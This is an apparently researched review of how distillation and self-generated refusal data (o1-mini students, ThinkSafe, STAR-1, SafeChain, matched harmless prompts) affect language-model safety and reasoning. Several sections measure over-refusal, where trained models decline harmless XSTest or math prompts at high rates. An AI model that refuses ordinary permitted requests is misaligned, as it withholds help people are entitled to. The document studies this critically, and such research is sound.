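The students already refused most harmful requests before training. The researchers trained them for two passes through the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them, here about 0.5% of the total parameters. They tested the students on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or nonsensical).

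| Model | Harmful answers before | After, main run | After, average of all runs | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 70.4% | 62.6% |

Gemma's harmful answers rose to at least 18.8% in each of five runs. Qwen's rose slightly in all five. Llama mostly became less coherent rather than more harmful. Its main run was the worst of four, and in the other three it gave slightly fewer harmful answers than before training. (The paper prints Llama's average as 12.7%, but its four results average 12.4%.) Those three runs also produced fewer safe answers, about 71% compared with 77% before training, because more answers were invalid.

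GPT-4o and o1-mini come from the same developer, but preference leakage would have hidden the increases in unsafe answers rather than caused them. The choice of judge matters for small changes. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 3,150 of Llama's answers, it marked 1.9 percentage points more of them as unsafe than GPT-4o did, a larger difference than the 1.4-point rise in Llama's main run.

Part of Qwen's increase in harmful answers came from better Swahili. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. After training, that share fell by about 10 points, and the share of harmful answers rose by a similar amount. Swahili makes up a tenth of the test, so this could account for about 1 point of the 2.6-point increase in Qwen's main run.

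Harmful answers also rose in larger students from the same families, from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B-chat and from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B-IT. The rise in Qwen3-14B, from 6.9% to 7.7%, was only about 27 answers and could be due to chance.

### Borderline answers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes, and the only one they tested is the kind of answer o1-mini gave. They had Gemma-3-12B-IT sort all 28,190 answers:

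- 57.2% were simple refusals, which decline plainly.
- 33.1% were borderline answers, which are technically safe but discuss the sensitive subject in some depth, or contain patterns such as lists that earlier work had linked to lost safety.
- 9.7% were neither, a category that includes irrelevant answers and answers that comply with the harmful request.

When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini acknowledged the motorways and the fall in unemployment but said they couldn't be separated from his crimes. After training, Gemma had learned the balanced form of this answer but not how to judge what to leave out. It also opened with the crimes, but then listed ideas of his that had appealed to Germans, including antisemitism.

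The researchers then trained new copies of the students on simple refusals only:

| Student | Harmful answers before | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only | GSM8K, simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 61.5% |

Llama and Qwen became safer than before any training. Gemma gave far fewer harmful answers than when it was trained on all the answers, but still more than twice as many as the original model.

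This doesn't prove that the borderline answers were responsible. Keeping only simple refusals also removes the 9.7% of answers that were neither, some of which may have been plainly harmful. It shrinks the dataset by 43% too, and a model trained on fewer examples has less opportunity to change. Training on a random sample of the same size would have controlled for the smaller dataset.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) did keep the size constant in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 250 safe DeepSeek-R1 responses at a time, including the reasoning. Some of these responses rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its harmless framing, such as a role the user wanted the model to play. Replacing them cut attack success from 45% to 21%, so responses that pass a safety filter can still teach a model to comply with harmful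 requests. Removing only the other kinds of risky reasoning made no difference.

Partial answers aren't necessarily bad training material, though. GPT-5's safe-completion training also encourages them, but it penalizes the model's own answers when they go too far. A student model trained only to imitate gets no feedback on its own answers.

Training on simple refusals may also have made the improved Llama and Qwen models more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The o1-mini study didn't test for this over-refusal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that over-refusal on XSTest reached 54.7% in one of their set-ups when they left out 100 harmless examples. They also found that the benefit of simple refusals varies by student model. When they trained four reasoning models to give one stock refusal with no reasoning, average attack success fell from 60% to 1% in Qwen3-14B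 but stayed at 63% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### Amplified teacher weaknesses

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggest that distillation magnified o1-mini's own weaknesses. They cite earlier work in which student models became more biased than their teachers, but they didn't test the idea on their own models.

Imitation alone doesn't predict an increase like Gemma's, because a student that copied o1-mini perfectly would give harmful answers 3.1% of the time. In Olmo 3, DPO exaggerated a difference in sycophancy between the preferred and rejected responses. SFT has no such contrast to exaggerate, so any overshoot must come from how the student generalizes to new prompts.

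*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation passes on a teacher's mistakes disproportionately, and that the effect grows as training relies more on the teacher. This supports the general idea, but does not by itself explain why a student would give harmful answers seven times as often as its teacher.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested more directly whether a teacher's attitude to harm passes to a student. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people for an operational goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen then used the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals, to train students built on different base models.

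| Model | Avoids harm, harm-avoiding version | Avoids harm, harm-accepting version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 56.3% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (student) | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (student) | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The attitude clearly passed to both students, but the gap between the two versions was smaller in the students than in the teacher. The attitude had no consistent effect on refusals in HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. The transfer was weaker with Mistral teachers and nearly disappeared in Granite. Hidden transfer from o1-mini is therefore possible, but these results give little reason to expect it to raise the rate of harmful answers from 3% to over 20%. A simpler possibility is that some of the unfiltered answers were harmful and the students copied them.

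### Forgetting

The remaining explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases what a model learned earlier. All three students lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points on GSM8K, so some forgetting did occur. Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider forgetting the most important cause of the loss of safety.

However, the arithmetic scores don't track safety. Llama and Gemma lost almost the same amount on GSM8K, but only Gemma became much less safe. Training on simple refusals left Llama's arithmetic slightly worse than training on all the answers did, but more than halved its harmful answers. Forgetting is also a less obvious explanation for lost refusals than for lost arithmetic, because more than half of the training answers were refusals.

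It is more plausible for Gemma, which loses its refusals easily. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained the same Gemma-2-2B-IT on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, with a larger Gemma as the teacher. The share of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. Fine-tuning on the same instructions without a teacher raised it to 53.2%, so the teacher didn't cause the increase.

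The format of the training text made a large difference. Those models were trained on text with the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which are also present when chat models are used normally. When Budathoki and colleagues left the markers out of training but kept them in the test, the distilled Gemma gave harmful answers only 19.2% of the time. Training in the model's normal format seems to overwrite more of its refusal behavior. Gemma could therefore have lost some of its safety in the o1-mini experiment regardless of which model wrote the answers.

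### What the design cannot separate

Isolating the effect of the mismatch between o1-mini and the students would require training each student on its own refusals to the same prompts. Without that comparison, the study can't separate the effect of o1-mini's writing from the effect of training a finished chat model only on answers to harmful prompts. Because it used a single teacher, it also can't show whether o1-mini's mix of answers was unusual.

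Six of the ten test languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese) don't appear in the training data. The main results group languages by how much text is available in them, and each group combines one language from the training data with two new ones. Gemma's harmful answers rose by 14 to 19 points in every group, but these group results don't show whether they rose more in the new languages.

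The learning rate, 2e-4, was high. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried rates down to 1e-5 and found no overall gain in safety at any of them. Gemma still gave harmful answers 19.8% of the time after all its weights were updated at 2e-5, so the high rate probably isn't the main cause of its harmful answers. But Zhang, Loye and colleagues got their best results at 5e-6, lower than any of these rates, and found that 1e-4 harmed both safety and reasoning.

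In a different study, *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse prompts asking for political manipulation, then trained it on its own refusals. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. Self-generated refusals can evidently make this model much safer, whereas o1-mini's answers didn't. But the two studies used different prompts, training settings and tests, and much of the gain may come from refusing indiscriminately.

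In a closer comparison from the same study, López-Ávila and colleagues mixed in helpful answers to harmless requests to limit over-refusal. Over-refusal was 15.2% when another model had written those answers and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written them itself, with a modest loss of safety. This suggests that the gap between the model writing the answers and the model being trained also matters in the harmless part of a safety dataset, although the two sets of answers weren't perfectly matched.

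Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to making the missing comparison in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on short refusals from an outside dataset, and another on the same refusals after the model had reworded them.

| Training data | Safe responses | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
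| None | 38.3% | 81.0% |
| Outside refusals | 99.5% | 26.6% |
| Same refusals, reworded by the target | 96.3% | 71.1% |

Here the model lost most of its arithmetic ability because it differed from the model that generated its training data, but it became no less safe. The contrast with models trained on o1-mini's refusals may be because this model initially answered most harmful requests, so it had little safety to lose and much to gain.

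### Other studies of distillation and safety

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model less safe even when preference training on similar data makes it safer. Tang and Yen gave two of their distilled students further safety training on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. SFT raised the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 21% to 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 9% to 65% in Granite, while DPO on matched prompts lowered it to 7% and 0.5%. The dataset's chosen responses could be responsible, since Kumar and colleagues judged most of them unsafe. A student that imitates unsafe responses learns to comply with harmful requests, but one trained with DPO can still learn that the rejected responses were worse.

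Other student models have kept some aspects of safety and lost others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examined models distilled from a reasoning teacher. These models produced toxic text for 20.3% of benign prompts, close to the 17.7% for ordinary chat models, but they reproduced more stereotypes and refused many harmless requests.

The clearest success used a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled this teacher into SmolLM2-1.7B, a base model with no existing refusal behavior to lose. They also trained on ordinary safety examples, which alone reduced attack success to 2.6%. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K to test whether the safety lasted.

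| Training | Attack success | After fine-tuning on math |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| With teacher-written responses | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| With student-written responses, scored by the teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Learning from the teacher's responses made the student slightly safer at first, but the advantage disappeared after the math training. It lasted much better when the student wrote the responses and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher correcting the student's own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's text. The two methods also used different measures of the gap between student and teacher, so who wrote the responses may not be the only reason.

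## Safety reasoning written by the student or by a teacher

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so its safety data usually contains reasoning as well as a refusal. A larger teacher model usually writes this data. In *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), each student instead wrote its own safety data after being told that the prompt was harmful. Most of the students became safer on this data than on teacher-written data, and lost little or no reasoning ability. But much of the gain in safety seems to come from the instruction to refuse rather than from who wrote the text, and some students became safer on another model's data than on their own.

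### How the student writes its own refusals

ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues first released in January 2026 and have since revised, works in four steps:

1. The student receives a harmful prompt with an instruction in front of it: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. The student writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A guard model, Llama Guard 3, discards any response that it classifies as unsafe.
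4. The student trains on the remaining responses with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without it.

The student also answers harmless prompts, without an instruction, and trains on those answers. The training is supervised fine-tuning on filtered data, not DPO, so the only possible mismatch is between the model that generated the data and the target model. That mismatch should be small, although the student wrote its refusals under an instruction that it won't see later.

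The method assumes that a model that complies with harmful requests can still recognize them. Lee and colleagues expect the method to fail on base models without safety training. The instruction usually worked on the models they tested. Llama Guard rejected 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts, 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's and 12.9% of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

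López-Ávila and colleagues had less success when they used the same recipe to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation. A single attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of their prompts. Their guard model, WildGuard, accepted only refusals, whereas Llama Guard accepted any response it did not classify as unsafe. Llama Guard's rules on elections also cover false information about voting but not persuasion. Dropping the failed prompts could remove the hardest cases from the training data. Retrying them with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%.

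### The closest safe target

Lee and colleagues describe the gap to the target with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_y r(y)\ln\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p$ is the student's distribution of responses to a prompt before safety training, and $r$ is the distribution of the training responses. The divergence is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as $r$ puts more probability on responses that the student would rarely write. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

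Let $\alpha$ be the share of the student's ordinary responses that the guard accepts, and let $p^+$ be the distribution of those accepted responses. For each of them, $p(y)=\alpha\,p^+(y)$. Substituting this into the definition gives, for any $r$ that contains only accepted responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\ln\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term measures how much the student must change to remove the unsafe responses, and it is the same whoever writes the data. The second term is zero only if $r$ matches the student's own accepted responses, so those responses are the closest safe target.

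Suppose a student gives an unsafe response 80% of the time, safe answer A 15% of the time and safe answer B 5% of the time. The guard accepts 20% of its responses, so the first term is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61 nats. The total then depends on the mix of A and B in the training data:

| Source of the training data | Answer A | Answer B | Divergence from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own accepted responses | 75% | 25% | 1.61 |
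| Student with a refusal instruction | 50% | 50% | 1.75 |
| Teacher | 10% | 90% | 2.56 |

The middle row represents ThinkSafe. The instruction makes safe answers more common, but it can also change their relative proportions. If it made A and B more common by the same factor, the cost would stay at 1.61.

For a whole dataset in which a share $\lambda$ of the prompts is harmful, Lee and colleagues prove that the average divergences of the two methods differ by

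$$K_{\text{teacher}}-K_{\text{ThinkSafe}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_b+\lambda\,(G_h-H)$$

$G_b$ and $G_h$ are the amounts the teacher adds (the second term above), averaged over harmless and harmful prompts respectively. $H$ is the amount the refusal instruction adds. ThinkSafe adds nothing on harmless prompts, so its data is closer to the student than the teacher's data is, unless the instruction greatly distorts the student's refusals.

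Lee and colleagues measured perplexity as an indirect check. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a teacher-written dataset. The student was about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing between one or two equally likely options for ThinkSafe's data, and about seven for STAR-1. Perplexity also falls when text is repetitive, and the researchers sampled the student's responses at a setting that favors its more probable tokens, so only part of the difference reflects how far each dataset is from the target.

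A closer target isn't necessarily a safer one. In the example, a model that matched any of the three distributions exactly would never give the unsafe response. If the match is imperfect and the target's divergence from the trained model is $\delta$, the chance of a response that the guard rejects is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$, or 9.5% when $\delta$ is 0.1. The same limit applies to a teacher's filtered data. The theory doesn't guarantee that real training will make $\delta$ small or that the benefit will extend to other kinds of prompt. "Safe" also means only that the guard accepted the response.

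The theory also limits how much filtering can affect ability. On harmless prompts, filtering can change the target's average score on any measure from 0 to 1 by at most the share of responses the guard rejects. That share was 0.7% for Qwen3-8B and 11.0% for the 1.5B DeepSeek model. The limit applies to the prompts used to make the data, not to the math and science tests Lee and colleagues used to measure reasoning.

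### Results against SafeChain and STAR-1

The main comparison is with two datasets written by teacher models. *SafeChain* (2025) introduced 40,000 examples with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model than any of the students. *STAR-1* (2025) has only 1,000 examples, which a judge model selected after a larger teacher wrote the reasoning using safety policies as a guide. ThinkSafe is more closely matched to SafeChain than to STAR-1 because it used SafeChain's prompts and the same three passes through the data.

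The students were four Qwen3 models and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's responses. Llama Guard 3 graded their answers to HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful prompts that includes jailbreaks. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across the three sets.

| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
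|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% | 60.4% | 48.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 49.6% | 30.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 41.5% | 24.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 38.9% | 18.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.0% | 61.0% | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 57.9% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.0% | 44.4% | 14.1% | 24.9% |

ThinkSafe did best on six of the seven students. SafeChain made the three larger Qwen3 students less safe, mainly on StrongREJECT, where Qwen3-8B's harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. It made all three DeepSeek students somewhat safer. Those students had already been trained on R1's output, so R1's text should be closer to their own, which fits the idea that the gap between the generating model and the model being trained matters. They also started out less safe than most of the Qwen3 models, so they had more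 room to improve.

The exception is the 8B DeepSeek model, which STAR-1 made much safer than ThinkSafe did. STAR-1 still has the better safety average (13.59 against 19.09, lower is better) when Lee and colleagues include refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts as a fourth score. A thousand well-chosen examples from a teacher can apparently work better than a much larger set written by the student.

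STAR-1 has drawbacks that the first table doesn't show. This table gives over-refusal on XSTest and the change in the average score on four reasoning tests, in percentage points.

| Student | Over-refusal: SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Reasoning: SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 22.4% | 6.4% | −5.1 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.6% | 10.8% | 2.0% | −3.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
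| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% | −0.5 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 6.8% | 1.2% | +2.6 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | −0.2 | −1.6 | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.4% | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 1.6% | 12.0% | 1.6% | −3.6 | −3.2 | −0.1 |

ThinkSafe never lowered a student's reasoning score by more than a point, while each teacher-written dataset lowered some students' scores by more than three. The apparent improvements in reasoning are less certain. Most of the 1.5B DeepSeek model's gain comes from AIME 2024, a math competition with only 30 problems, and Qwen3-8B improved by about the same amount with all three datasets, regardless of who wrote them.

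The pattern held in two larger students. ThinkSafe lowered the safety average from 17.4 to 3.0 in Qwen3-14B and from 19.7 to 5.6 in Qwen3-32B, with almost no change in reasoning scores. SafeChain raised the safety average above 31 in both models and lowered their reasoning scores by about three points each.

### How much comes from the instruction

ThinkSafe and SafeChain differ in more than who wrote the responses. SafeChain did not instruct its teacher to refuse, and it filters more strictly, keeping a prompt only if all five sampled responses are safe. Lee and colleagues applied that procedure to the students' own responses, without the refusal instruction. Qwen3-8B's safety average rose slightly, from 19.6 to 21.3. With the instruction, it fell to 4.5.

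The filter explains much of this failure. If the student answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, all five responses are safe with probability $\alpha^5$. A prompt the student answers safely 90% of the time passes the filter 59% of the time, whereas one it answers safely 20% of the time passes about 0.03% of the time. The student therefore trains almost entirely on prompts it already handles well.

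This test also helps split ThinkSafe's advantage over SafeChain into two parts. Qwen3-8B's safety average was 29.4 after training on R1's responses, 21.3 after training on its own responses written without the instruction, and 4.5 after training on those written with it. Changing which model wrote the responses accounts for about 8 points, and adding the instruction and relaxing the filter account for about 17. This split is rough because the two models' responses would have passed the strict filter on different prompts.

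The reasoning in the refusals also matters. When Lee and colleagues removed it and left only the student's final refusals, the 7B DeepSeek model's safety average was 44.4, no better than before training, compared with 29.5 when the reasoning was included. Qwen3-4B's score on the reasoning tests fell from 77.2 to 57.8, even though it had written all of its training data itself. Qwen3-0.6B was an exception and became slightly safer without the reasoning.

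Asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing produced less safe students. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra task weakened the demand to refuse. Putting the instruction after the prompt instead of before it made little difference to Qwen3-0.6B.

### Data from another model family

In its cleanest test of whether it matters which model wrote the data, *ThinkSafe* swaps datasets between two students of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5B DeepSeek model each wrote a dataset with the refusal instruction, then trained on the other's.

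The DeepSeek model became safer when trained on Qwen's data than on its own. Its safety average, where lower is safer, fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's data and 8.0 points with its own. The larger 7B DeepSeek model also improved more on Qwen3-8B's data, by 25.3 points compared with 14.3 on its own. The Qwen models were safer to begin with and probably generated better safety reasoning. Better reasoning in the training data can therefore improve safety more, even when the data is less like the target model's own responses.

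Reasoning scores fell in every test where a model was trained on another model's data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on the DeepSeek model's data, compared with half a point after training on its own data. Some of that loss might come from formatting, since the DeepSeek models leave out the marker that normally opens a reasoning section.

Lee and colleagues also tried larger teachers from the student's own family, again with the refusal instruction. They report the ratio of the gain in reasoning to the gain in safety, and no larger teacher gave the 1.5B DeepSeek model a better ratio than its own data did. But if reasoning improves, a smaller gain in safety raises this ratio, so it can't be used to tell which data made the student safest.

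Xie and colleagues had a target model reword short refusals from a dataset called DirectRefusal. They repeated the experiment with STAR-1 and with R1-ACT, in which every response assesses the request in a fixed sequence of steps. The reasoning figures are averages over four tests.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, reworded | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
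| No safety training | 57.8% | | 38.3% | |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording recovered part of the lost reasoning ability in all three cases and hardly affected average safety. With 600 DirectRefusal examples, rewording all of them raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The losses were greatest, and rewording helped most, in the two datasets with a fixed format. The damage may therefore come partly from training repeatedly on the same pattern, as well as from a mismatch with the target model. However, rewording DirectRefusal lowered the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%.

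### Fresh responses and a shared guard

ThinkSafe's dataset stays fixed while the student changes, so its text gradually becomes less typical of what the student would write. To see how much this hurts the results, Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two methods in which Qwen3-0.6B kept writing new responses during training.

| Method | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
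| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a closer match on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with Llama Guard's score as part of the reward | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| New responses scored by the instructed student | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

In the last method, a frozen copy of the student received the refusal instruction and supplied its next-token probabilities. This method made the student only slightly safer than ThinkSafe did and took about twelve times as long. Another improvement required less compute: keeping the fixed dataset but training the student to match its original next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, not just the sampled answers. The comparison covers only one small model.

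Llama Guard both filtered ThinkSafe's data and graded the harmful-answer tests, which can make a model look safer than it is. Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with WildGuard and got nearly the same results, with a safety average of 4.9 for Qwen3-4B instead of 5.1. Llama Guard had removed less than 1% of the larger Qwen models' responses anyway, so its filtering had little chance to skew the data toward responses it rates as safe. Reinforcement learning used Llama Guard's score directly and still did worse than ThinkSafe. But while WildGuard graded the XSTest refusals, Llama Guard remained the only grader of harmful answers, so any kind of harm it misses would go uncounted.

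### When the harmful request is in an image

A refusal instruction works less well when a harmful request appears in a picture than when it appears in text. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, tested this on LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images and text. The instruction cut attack success from 55.6% to zero when the harmful requests were in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the same requests were inside an image. The comparison is slightly uneven, because in the text test the model received no image and did not use its normal multimodal reasoning.

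The researchers therefore had the student draft its reasoning under a general safety instruction, revise the draft to identify the harm, and then write the final answer under separate guidance. They compared the result with Think-in-Safety, which contains an outside teacher's reasoning for the same 4,055 inputs.

| Model and training data | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, no safety training | 58.1% | 30.7% |
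| LLaVA-CoT, teacher-written | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, student-written | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| R1-OneVision, no safety training | 60.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-OneVision, teacher-written | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| R1-OneVision, student-written | 2.6% | 58.7% |

Models trained on safety reasoning they wrote themselves were about as safe as those trained on a teacher's reasoning, and their over-refusal was 11 to 16 points lower. In one test, the user showed a basketball game and asked whether the sentence "Shoot!!" was safe. The teacher-trained model noticed the sporting context but refused because the word was ambiguous, while the model trained on its own reasoning answered that the sentence was safe.

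Having the student write its own training data again did little for safety by itself. After LLaVA-CoT was trained on its own unguided responses, attacks still succeeded 51.4% of the time. Adding the general instruction lowered this to 40.5%, guiding the reasoning lowered it to 29.9%, and guiding the final answer as well lowered it to 1.7%. Across these versions, over-refusal on one of the two test sets rose only from 48.5% to 57.5%, compared with 82.0% for the teacher's data.

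The student had also answered the harmless inputs itself, without guidance, so the lower over-refusal could come from better answers to harmless requests rather than better refusals.

### Over-refusal and fixed refusals

The refusals in DirectRefusal are nearly identical, each preceded by the same short reasoning. After training on it, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests, and the other Qwen3 students refused between 32% and 62%. Harmful answers from Qwen3-0.6B fell to 30.7%, lower than ThinkSafe's 37.4%, but a model that refuses most harmless requests is of little use. Short refusals copied from o1-mini also made some students safer, in a study that did not measure how often the students refused harmless prompts.

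Very few examples are enough to cause over-refusal. When Xie and colleagues trained their reasoning model on ten DirectRefusal examples, safe responses rose from 38% to 89%, but over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from zero to 48%. Ten harmful examples from R1-ACT raised over-refusal to 56%, but the full R1-ACT dataset, which also teaches the model to recognize harmless requests, raised it only to 19%.

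The training method matters too. After training on all of STAR-1, Xie and colleagues measured 51% over-refusal, while Lee and colleagues measured 7% in Qwen3-8B. Xie and colleagues updated all the model's weights, whereas Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which changes far fewer. The base models also differed.

A student doesn't have to copy its source's over-refusal. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher steered towards refusal turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student distilled from it did not over-refuse. ThinkSafe similarly uses the refusal instruction only on harmful prompts, so its students also see ordinary answers to harmless prompts in the same dataset.

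### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

Ordinary answers may not be enough if they look nothing like the harmful prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, training a model to refuse a prompt about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents also teaches it to associate refusal with filing cabinets, documents and offices.

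To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training prompts and keep everything else. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed initially refused 3.6% of the cleaned prompts. After fine-tuning on harmful prompts and refusals alone, it refused all of them. Adding general instructions to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 71%, and rewriting the cleaned prompts to resemble the originals less reduced it further to 45%.

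Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned prompts as the harmless half of the training data. They compared 248 of these prompts with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| Test on Llama 3 | Before | With Alpaca | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refuses school math (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
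| Answers harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The small matched set worked far better than the large general one, although over-refusal remained well above its starting level and safety was slightly worse. The model trained on the Alpaca mixture refused nearly every school math problem, which is an unusually bad result, so a better-tuned general mixture might have narrowed the difference. Keyword matching identified the refusals, which adds some error.

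A further test supports the explanation more directly. When the researchers built the harmless data from looser rewrites of the same prompts, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%. Harmful answers fell from 8.0% to about 4%, so the closer match also made the model slightly less safe.

López-Ávila and colleagues applied a similar idea to student-written data. Their Qwen3-8B had refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training only on its own refusals. Lee and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, which also trained on its own answers to harmless prompts, refused 1.2%. The two studies used different harmful prompts, but the most obvious reason for the large difference is that the first model was trained without harmless prompts.

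Who writes those harmless answers seems to matter as well. In the earlier comparison, over-refusal fell when Qwen's own answers replaced another model's, but WildGuard had checked only Qwen's answers for compliance, so the check could have caused the drop. In a separate comparison, Qwen wrote both sets of harmless answers and WildGuard checked only one, and the check brought no significant improvement. That makes authorship the likelier cause, although the two comparisons used different prompts.

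For more precise control, López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is a request for an argument condemning its enforcement as malicious. Adding about 5,000 such harmless prompts to the training data cut over-refusal on new harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the matching harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

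The same approach reduced over-refusal on the new harmless prompts from 82.0% to 28.7% in a 7B DeepSeek-R1-Distill model and, in a matching run, from 53.0% to 4.6% in Qwen3-8B. The same harmless prompts can therefore leave two students with quite different refusal boundaries.

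## Reports from three training pipelines

In three accounts from 2026, developers describe running into these problems. When Bilibili, a Chinese video company, trained the small chat model Index-1.9B, it replaced human-written refusals with ones its own model wrote. Researchers at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing tried three times to teach their Portuguese model Manacá to refuse, using DPO on pairs from different sources, and failed each time. For *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained agents on data from 27 models, including proprietary ones because the open ones weren't safe enough.

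Only Bilibili compared two writers for the same job, and it published no measurements. The Manacá report gives a few small counts of failures. Plaut's results are much more thorough but concern a different question.

| | Index-1.9B | Manacá | Plaut's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Bilibili's own, after SFT | the laboratory's own, after SFT | four finished chat models, 7 to 14 billion parameters |
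| Writer of chosen responses | people, or the target told to refuse | outside sources, or the target | any of 27 models |
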